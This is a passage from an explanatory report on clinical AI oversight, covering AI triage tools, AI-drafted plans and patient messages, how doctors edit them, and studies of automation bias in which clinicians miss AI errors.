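The manufacturer also has close ties to this research. Danaher Corporation funded the economic study. It owns Beckman Coulter, which bought the start-up behind TriageGO, and Radiometer, which now sells the technology. Levin and Hinson work for a Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties, and Taylor reports research funding from Beckman Coulter. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a replication by a team without a stake in the product would make the evidence much stronger.

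### Did agreeing with the tool make nurses better?

Nurses at the three departments recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation. Nurses with high agreement rates generally did better than the tool would have done alone, and those with lower rates did worse than the tool on every measure. A hospital manager might conclude that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

The pattern of better nurses agreeing more with the tool would appear even if the tool influenced no one. For example, a tool might correctly answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs a high-acuity rating, 80% of the time. Without seeing the tool's answer, nurse A is right 90% of the time and nurse B 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. Nurse A gives the same answer as the tool when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), so they agree 74% of the time.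 For nurse B the figures are 48% and 8%, or 56% agreement. Nurse A, who is more accurate than the tool, therefore agrees with it more often than nurse B, who is less accurate than it.

Taylor and colleagues, quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?*, acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen" to begin with, which helped them judge when to follow the tool.

A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the tool. If the nurses who agreed with the tool most often did better than it did, their advantage must have come from the patients on whom they disagreed with it.

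Taylor and colleagues conclude that keeping human decision-making is critical. Their data support this for the high-agreement nurses but not for the low-agreement nurses, whose patients would have received more accurate ratings if the tool had decided alone. An average over all the nurses does not show this difference, and a hospital would need to know which group a nurse belongs to before acting on it.

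A hospital could measure how the AI's recommendation affects nurses' urgency ratings by hiding it at randomly chosen visits and comparing the ratings made with and without it. It could also ask nurses to record a rating before and after seeing the recommendation, which would show how often they change their minds and whether the change is an improvement.

### Predicting admission at Mount Sinai

A study at six Mount Sinai Health System hospitals in New York seems to give a less favorable picture of what nurses contribute. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked nurses at the end of triage to predict, yes or no, whether the patient would be admitted. The researchers compared the predictions that 574 nurses made for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024 with those of a machine learning model.

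The model estimates a probability of admission, so its results depend on how high the probability must be before it counts as a "yes".

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% | 52.2% |
| Model, "yes" from 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Model, "yes" from 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% | 77.1% |

The model did better than the nurses on all four measures when the cut-off was 30%. Nover and colleagues then took a majority vote of the nurses' answers and the model's, using the 50% cut-off for the model. The combination was right 86.2% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone.

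Accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for the clinic's messages. The hospitals admitted about 19% of these patients, so predicting "no admission" for every patient would have been right about 81% of the time. The model's most accurate setting misses more than half of all admissions. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case from a community hospital, where nurses were right 85.8% of the time but identified only 36.6% of the patients who were later admitted.

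The nurses at Mount Sinai also contributed to the model's predictions. Its inputs included the ESI level and notes that the nurse had just entered, and the ESI level was among its three strongest single predictors. The experiment therefore tested whether one more yes-or-no answer from the nurse helps a model that already has the nurse's assessment. A model without those two inputs might have gained more from the answer.

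A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how sure the nurse is. Nover and colleagues cite a study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall, but better when they were confident that a patient needed admission. A system could therefore let a confident nurse overrule the score, which a majority vote does not allow.

Triage is about how long a patient can safely wait, so even a perfect prediction of whether they will need to be admitted some hours later would not be triage. A person with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same day. A frail man with a slowly worsening infection may be able to wait an hour but still need a week in the hospital. In Mount Sinai's records from 2019 to 2024, 35% of level 1 patients were not admitted, and more of the admitted patients came from level 3 than from levels 1 and 2 combined.

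Errors in predicting admission and errors in triage also have different consequences. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* presents the model as a way to plan beds, like a hotel reservation. A wrong prediction may leave a bed empty while another patient waits for one, whereas a wrong triage rating may leave a patient with a clot in the lung sitting in the waiting room. TriageGO uses the probability of admission only to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5, after checking for the more dangerous outcomes.

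The hospitals did not use the Mount Sinai model's predictions in patients' care during the study, so no clinician reviewed them. Mount Sinai plans to test the model in live use next.

### Primary care, where the patient sees the rating first

In an emergency department, the patient is already with a nurse when the software produces its rating, but many primary care tools advise patients directly at home. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies that had followed such tools prospectively with real patients. They found four, and all four tools used fixed rules or decision trees written in advance, not machine learning or an LLM.

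Three of the studies compared the tool's advice with a clinician's judgment.

| Country | People compared | Reference standard | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 877 | Nurse | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canada | 581 | Physician | 2% | 27% (emergency patients only) |
| Netherlands | 126 | Nurse by telephone | 11% | 8% |

Much of the variation in under-triage rates may come from how the researchers defined under-triage. The Canadian study counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm, while the Finnish study counted any advice less urgent than the nurse's. Nearly half of the Canadian study's participants were also in emergency departments rather than primary care. The Finnish study classed advice as unsafe only if the nurse rated the case urgent and the tool rated it non-urgent, which happened in 21 of the 877 assessments (2.4%). The researchers reviewed 21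 critical assessments individually and found no patient whose safety had been compromised.

Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the three studies and estimated that 90.8% of the advice was safe, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.9% to 99.5%. That interval is so wide that a clinic can learn almost nothing from it about what to expect from its own tool. None of the studies assessed adverse events, so the absence of reported serious harm is weak evidence of safety. The studies also didn't check whether the tools were less accurate for some groups of patients, although two had collected enough data to do so.

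In the fourth study, from the US, patients used a Covid-19 tool in their clinic's online portal. More than half of those it rated as emergencies did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have been right to stay at home, but patients in this setting often override the software.

In these studies, clinicians checked the ratings mainly so that researchers could measure accuracy. In ordinary use, a clinician checks the tool's advice only if the patient gets in touch. This can leave the most serious errors unchecked, because a patient wrongly advised to stay at home has a reason not to call. Over-triage leads to an unnecessary visit, but it is easier to correct because the patient reaches a clinician who can send them home.

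Health services are adopting newer tools faster than researchers are testing them. England announced a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App in 2026, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety. The four studies provide little evidence of how such a system will perform if it relies on machine learning or an LLM. These can handle a patient's own wording but may also make errors that would not occur with fixed rules.

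### Sorting messages at Duke

Duke's endocrinology division, which treats diabetes and other hormonal conditions, uses an LLM for a more limited task: labeling patient messages by their likely purpose, such as scheduling, a form or an insurance authorization. The division receives hundreds of these messages a week, and triage nurses answer them or forward them to the right person. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) built the system with these nurses, who see the label before opening a message and can sort the inbox by it.

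As of February 2026, the nurses still reviewed each message and decided where it should go. The team reports that average turnaround has fallen from about three days to one. DIHI's account doesn't include an error rate for the labels or a comparison group, and a formal evaluation was still under way.

A label can affect a patient even when a nurse reads every message, because it changes the reading order. If Joan had written "Can I move Thursday's appointment up? I keep getting out of breath", the system might have labeled her message "scheduling". A nurse who opened the messages labeled urgent first would have reached hers late in the day.

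DIHI is working with Epic, the records supplier, to route simple administrative messages automatically. A clinical message mislabeled as administrative would then go straight to a scheduler without a nurse reading it. The scheduler might notice the word "breath" and call a nurse, but might also only look for an earlier appointment. The most useful number before Duke turns this feature on would be how many messages labeled as administrative contain a symptom that a nurse would act on. The nurses could count these now, while they still read every message.

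## Follow-up plans and patient messages: how doctors edit a draft

A scan in the emergency department shows a small clot in Joan Pruitt's lung, and she goes home with a blood thinner. Someone at her clinic must now decide how soon to see her again, which tests she needs before then, and what to tell her about warning signs. Software can draft all of this for a doctor to check.

A triage nurse who disagrees with an urgency rating of level 3 picks another number, but a drafted plan may contain twenty statements, and the doctor can keep, reword or delete each one. The doctor also has to notice omissions that nothing on the screen marks, such as a missing warning about bleeding while Joan takes the blood thinner.

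### What the doctor sees and signs

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe one such review step. They tested g-AMIE, a version of the company's experimental medical chatbot AMIE. It interviews the patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or medical recommendation tailored to that person. A second AI program checks each reply before the patient receives it and rewrites any that breaks this rule.

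g-AMIE first takes a general history, then asks questions that help to separate the likeliest diagnoses. At the end it summarizes the conversation and invites corrections. In one test, an actor playing a woman with burning stomach pain used this last step to mention vomit that looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE had not asked about it.

The software then writes a SOAP note, a standard format for medical records. The note's four parts are Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (possible diagnoses, with reasons) and Plan (tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up). The software also drafts a message that explains the diagnosis and the plan to the patient.

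The supervising doctor reviews the case in a "clinician cockpit", a web page that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The doctor checks the note and message against the transcript and can edit them, but cannot edit the transcript. The doctor then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient. No diagnosis or plan reaches the patient without this approval, so g-AMIE's advice is at A2 on the autonomy gradient.

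The doctor doesn't have to attend the interview and can review the case later. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation, so a doctor has to be available at the time.

### Sixty simulated patients

Actors played the patients in 60 scripted cases. They went through each case once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant (a clinician who often works under a doctor's supervision). The 20 early-career doctors, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants worked under the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE, and wrote the same kind of note and message.

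Twenty more experienced doctors, all of whom had supervised other clinicians, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They did not know whether a person or an AI had taken the history, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Finally, 19 other doctors rated the notes and messages before and after editing, as well as the supervising doctors' decisions.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
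|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising doctor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Supervising doctor saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan | 50% | 58.3% | 60% |
| Edits improved the quality of the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Raters judged the overall result favorably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |

The supervising doctors approved g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, but they often changed something first. Across all groups and all sections of the file, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the time. They often added a test or advised more urgent care. They also removed false details, which appeared about as often in the clinicians' notes as in g-AMIE's. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Other edits shortened the text, because g-AMIE's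 notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

Partly because of this length, reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians'. It still took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier AMIE study. The saving would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic, where doctors talk to patients instead of typing to them. The figure also excludes the extra consultation that some patients would need after the review. In interviews, the supervising doctors described editing as mentally demanding, partly because one note had to serve the patient, other clinicians and the billing office.

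The edits did not reliably improve the results. Independent raters judged that the edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnosis in four cases and reduced it in 13. They considered the supervising doctor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43% they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other 7% they thought there was too little information. A hospital that tracked only the 93% approval rate would have missed this disagreement.

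Part of the explanation may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good. In an automated comparison with the scripted answers, its first-choice diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, versus 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53% for the early-career doctors. When a draft is already strong, edits can improve it less and harm it more. Vedadi and colleagues add that the supervising doctors had no training in the task, and that they and the raters may have imagined different clinical settings.

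Doctors still have good reason to edit drafts. In the case of the woman with stomach pain, the supervising doctor added safety advice to her message. An edit like this could save a life yet barely change a rating of overall quality, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings captured such edits poorly.

g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' checklists, more than either group of clinicians, but Stutz and Harris (2025) write in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the study probably underestimates clinicians considerably, because doctors in particular are not used to withholding advice during a consultation. In a later simulation of Google DeepMind's "AI co-clinician", experienced doctors identified critical warning signs better than the AI did, according to The Decoder. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the g-AMIE study and employed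 its authors.

### When should the patient come back?

Editing improved one part of g-AMIE's plans, the advice on follow-up. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better than g-AMIE at identifying the right follow-up, though all three groups often left out follow-up that a case required. Edits to g-AMIE's choice of tests, which was already strong, generally made the plan worse. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a doctor with two minutes to edit a plan would do better to spend them on the follow-up than on the list of tests.

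One possible reason is that the right return date depends on facts outside the interview. Suppose the software proposes a follow-up visit for Joan in four weeks, but Dr. Brandt changes this to one week because she lives alone and has mixed up her tablets before. The study's ratings cover whether follow-up was appropriate in general, so they do not show how often doctors would make such a change.

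When a doctor corrects the follow-up interval in a message, the booking request has to change too. If Dr. Brandt changes the message to "one week" but the booking request still has four, Joan will get an appointment three weeks later than he advised. The cockpit did not connect messages to booking requests. Doctors who had used it asked for ways to schedule blood tests and scans, call the patient back or arrange emergency care, because approving a message or requesting a consultation did not cover what they wanted to do.

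### Real patients, with a doctor watching

Researchers have since tested AMIE with real patients under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 people who had booked urgent visits at a Boston primary care clinic. Adam Rodman, who has argued for moving clinicians from "in the loop" to "on the loop", helped lead the study. In this version, AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses and presented them as topics to discuss with their clinician.

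A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen. This supervisor had to stop the chat if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if its statements could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the seven supervisors had to stop a chat. They spoke to patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

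None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and the patients knew that a doctor was watching. This kind of supervision saves doctors no time, because a doctor has to watch each chat from beginning to end.

Clinicians were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they reported not having had a chance to review either one. Research staff had to transfer and email the files, so a better connection to the clinic's records might solve much of the problem. When a resident (a doctor in training) saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior doctor who oversaw the plan.

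In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE produced a plan for each patient, but the researchers kept it from both patients and clinicians, so the study did not test how clinicians edit an AI's plan. Doctors who later compared the plans without knowing their source found AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of the medical record, a conversation with the patient and often a physical examination. A doctor editing AMIE's plans might therefore spend much of the time removing unnecessary tests.

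### Drafted replies in everyday use

Many doctors already see AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages in their inboxes. At a large New York health system, software drafted a reply to every incoming message. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analyzed the health system's logs from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the AI. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

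NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff who started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch. Some of the difference may be because staff chose drafts for the easier messages.

The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff never answered. Suppose 100 messages arrive and staff answer 20. If they start from the draft for about a fifth of those 20, they use four drafts and save 96 seconds in total. Looking at each of the other 96 drafts for one second would take up all the time saved.

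Other hospitals had similar experiences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes live pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the pilot with 17.5% use, the figure rose to 35.8% after nurses joined, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Physicians at UC San Diego Health who had access to AI drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying, and they wrote longer replies (Tai-Seale et al., 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*). In the study's examples, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance.

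A draft may still help a doctor even if it saves no time. Hu and colleagues include a pilot with 162 clinicians in which reading and writing times did not change, but scores for workload and exhaustion fell. Perhaps correcting a draft is less tiring than writing each reply from scratch.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of drafted replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* and found the same combination of low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings. The live pilots mostly used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so clinicians might well use more of today's drafts. But a better model would not by itself solve the New York problem, because even an excellent draft is a distraction if the message needs no answer.

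### Can editing take longer than writing?

Physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than they would writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The study behind this claim, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. It did not measure how long editing or writing took.

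The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians. They set aside about 144,000 for training models and ran their tests on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. For two of these sets, paid clinicians wrote reference replies without the time pressure of a normal working day.

An LLM trained for the task then compared each sentence of the clinician's reply with the AI's draft. Sentences in the reply with no match in the draft counted as content the clinician would have to add, and any part of the draft with no match in the reply counted as content to delete.

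Suppose Dr. Brandt would have written four sentences to Joan, and the software drafts fourteen. If only one sentence in the draft matches one of Dr. Brandt's in content, the draft covers 25% of what Dr. Brandt wanted to say, and 7% of the draft is usable. Dr. Brandt would have to delete the other thirteen sentences and add the three that are missing.

On 300 real messages, drafts from three small models without special adaptation included an average of 26% of the content the clinicians wrote, and 7% of the drafted text matched that content. The drafts matched much better on general themes, such as explaining a test result or planning the next step, but the specifics often differed.

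The models were especially weak at asking questions. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, a 2025 analysis of primary care drafts, also found problems with follow-up questions. Its assessors noted weaknesses in information gathering for 37% of general messages and strengths for 30%. To fix this kind of fault, the doctor has to add the missing question rather than trim the text.

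Seegmiller and colleagues' method probably overstates how much work editing takes. It treats every unmatched sentence as one the doctor would delete, but a busy doctor may leave in a harmless line of sympathy. Another doctor's good reply would also lose points for including different details.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that editing 75% of a draft could take longer than writing a reply, and that drafts won't help substantially until physicians need to edit less than 30%. Physicians he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Dartmouth reports that adapting the models to each physician's communication style reduced the expected editing by 26%. The team plans to measure actual editing time next.

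### What the number of edits can tell a clinic

Even an exact record of every edit would not show whether doctors were reviewing drafts well. Suppose Dr. Brandt and a colleague each review 100 drafted plans, ten of which contain a serious error. Each doctor edits ten plans and approves the other 90 unchanged, so the clinic records an edit rate of 10% for both. Dr. Brandt corrects all ten errors. The colleague corrects one error and shortens nine plans that were merely wordy, so nine patients receive a plan with a serious error.

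A low edit rate can mean that the drafts are good or that the doctor is not reading them carefully. A high rate can mean that the drafts are poor, that the doctor is careful, or that the doctor prefers their own wording.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Changing Joan's return visit from four weeks to one alters very little text but could prevent a serious complication, while deleting a whole paragraph of reassurance may make no medical difference. Vedadi and colleagues therefore asked doctors to rate the clinical significance of their own edits, which is more informative than counting words. But the independent raters in the same study disagreed with how those doctors had edited almost half of g-AMIE's messages.

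A clinic could learn more by giving a second clinician a random sample of the original drafts, including some that the first doctor approved unchanged. The second clinician would mark the errors without seeing the first doctor's edits, and the clinic would compare the marks with the edits to see what share of the errors the first doctor caught. Checking the edited versions as well would show how often the doctor introduced new errors. This would take extra clinical time, but a fairly small sample would be enough to tell Dr. Brandt's reviews from the colleague's.

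## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

Automation bias leads clinicians to make errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software gave no warning. Joan Pruitt might write to her clinic a week after leaving the emergency department to say that her calf has swollen. Dr. Brandt would make an error of commission if he approved a draft reply that blamed her knee operation. A nurse would make an error of omission by leaving the message until the next day because the software had not flagged it.

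### Eighteen messages, four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch errors like the one in Joan's draft. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to edit and send. Four replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

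In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of 20 doctors missed the error in each of four faulty drafts. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits, so at least four doctors per draft edited the text but left the error in. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors called the drafts safe to use and 90% called them trustworthy.

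Every doctor received a draft with every message, so the study cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes without one. Some might have given outdated vaccine advice from memory. The result should still worry any clinic that relies on a doctor's approval to catch errors, because the errors went out in the messages regardless of their cause.

### Does experience protect a reviewer?

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is the usual benchmark for automation bias in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust,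 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated, and its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, which probably helped the radiologists, so the damage relative to having no AI would be smaller than these drops suggest.

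Experience at most halved the problem in this experiment but seems to have removed it in another. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each of these figures is based on only 30 readings. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts and more self-confident people followed wrong advice less often.

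A skeptical attitude to AI may not help much. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians, whatever their opinion of AI, gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. The problem is not specific to machines, either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

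### Trials of wrong advice from language models

Unlike a suggested mammogram grade, LLM advice comes with fluent reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of the effects of such advice, conducted in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

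Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Around 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

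The course did not fully protect these doctors from the AI's errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points reflect the benefit of good advice that the second group didn't get.

A Spanish study comes closer to separating the influence of wrong advice from mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in about half, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% if not.

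The 17-point gap could be due to chance in a study of this size. The 38.8% means that doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer, so a hospital that counted every agreement with a wrong suggestion as automation bias would overstate the problem. The assistant also helped overall. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

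### When citations and explanations mislead

Developers often add sources or explanations so that clinicians can check the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM assistant that cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw the assistant's answers, judged whether the citations supported them, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

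In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. But a doctor can easily read a real source, find that it fits the assistant's answer, and overlook that it does not fit the patient.

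Explanations had mixed effects in a randomized experiment with 101 US radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave them 20 real cases with images. A control group worked without AI, while the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group's.

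Showing radiologists a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve their accuracy, although doctors are taught to consider alternatives this way. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong. Those shown step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those shown only a diagnosis. GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so the groups did not all see the same wrong advice. Still, a clinic should test the exact screen its doctors will use, because the format can matter as much as whether there is an explanation.

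### When the software is silent

In most of these experiments, the reviewer saw wrong advice. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of missing advice, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large enough to worry about.

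Missed alerts can be common in practice. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians had no easy way to discover how often it was wrong, because a missed case produces no alert to prompt a nurse to examine the patient. The finding does not show that clinicians relied on the absence of an alert.

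A draft can also omit one fact while covering everything else. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, such omissions may be especially hard to find. The paper also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so checking a draft can work very well.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports another success. One AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who used the draft, only the least experienced left these details in. The drafts also omitted items in six cases, but the physicians omitted the same items in 21 of the 36 matching notes they wrote by hand. A doctor who has just treated a patient knows whether there was a splint, while Biro's doctors had no such memory to check the draft against and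 had to recognize a dangerous pattern in a stranger's message.

### Forty minutes or four hours

Reviewers also miss errors because they lack time. Suppose a nurse at Joan's clinic must approve 120 proposals a day. This takes 40 minutes at 20 seconds each, but four hours at two minutes each. Twenty seconds is enough to see that a booking is for the right patient and looks sensible, but rarely enough to open the chart and find a recent operation.

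Longer documents take much more time to review. Clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing an AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*. At that rate, 120 notes would take nine hours.

The clinic could spend two minutes on the 20 riskiest proposals and 20 seconds on the other 100, about 73 minutes in total. This is a sensible compromise if somebody can identify the riskiest proposals in advance. If the same software does the sorting, a mistake about Joan's urgency would also put her in the group that gets 20 seconds.

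### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors they studied became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, a nurse who checks 120 a day will find about one error, and the other 119 checks will seem unnecessary. The nurse may never hear about an error that got through, since a patient who waited too long may turn up weeks later at another hospital. Experience can therefore make it seem reasonable to check less closely.

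Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when the software is more accurate. Suppose 10% of one system's proposals are wrong and the nurse catches 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and 20 errors reach patients. With a better system, 1% are wrong, but the nurse has relaxed and catches only 30% of the errors, so seven reach patients. Patients are safer overall, but the nurse spends about five and a half hours reviewing 1,000 proposals, at 20 seconds per proposal, and prevents only three errors.

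The experiments used far more errors than this: 22% of the drafts in Biro's study, 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten, and half of the cases for the doctors who received flawed advice in Pakistan. Clinicians at work may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did. But they might also try harder when a real patient is at risk, so a clinic cannot predict its own catch rate from these studies.

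Reviewers can also overlook a gradual decline in the AI's reliability. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an AI became less reliable over four blocks of cases. The 48 participants lost some confidence in their decisions and some trust in the AI, but only 12.5% reported afterwards that it had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 37.5% did. Someone who compares the AI's results across many cases would be better placed to notice a decline than someone approving cases one at a time.

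### Recording one's own judgment first

One common proposal is for clinicians to write down their own answer before they see the AI's, in the hope that this will make them less inclined to adopt a wrong answer from the AI. g-AMIE's review screen presents a finished note and does not require this step.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first in a randomized trial of 70 US physicians. The AI-first group scored 85% and the answer-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. However, the trial did not plant errors, and the AI's advice was usually good, so doctors who relied on it would score well even if they were also more likely to follow a bad suggestion.

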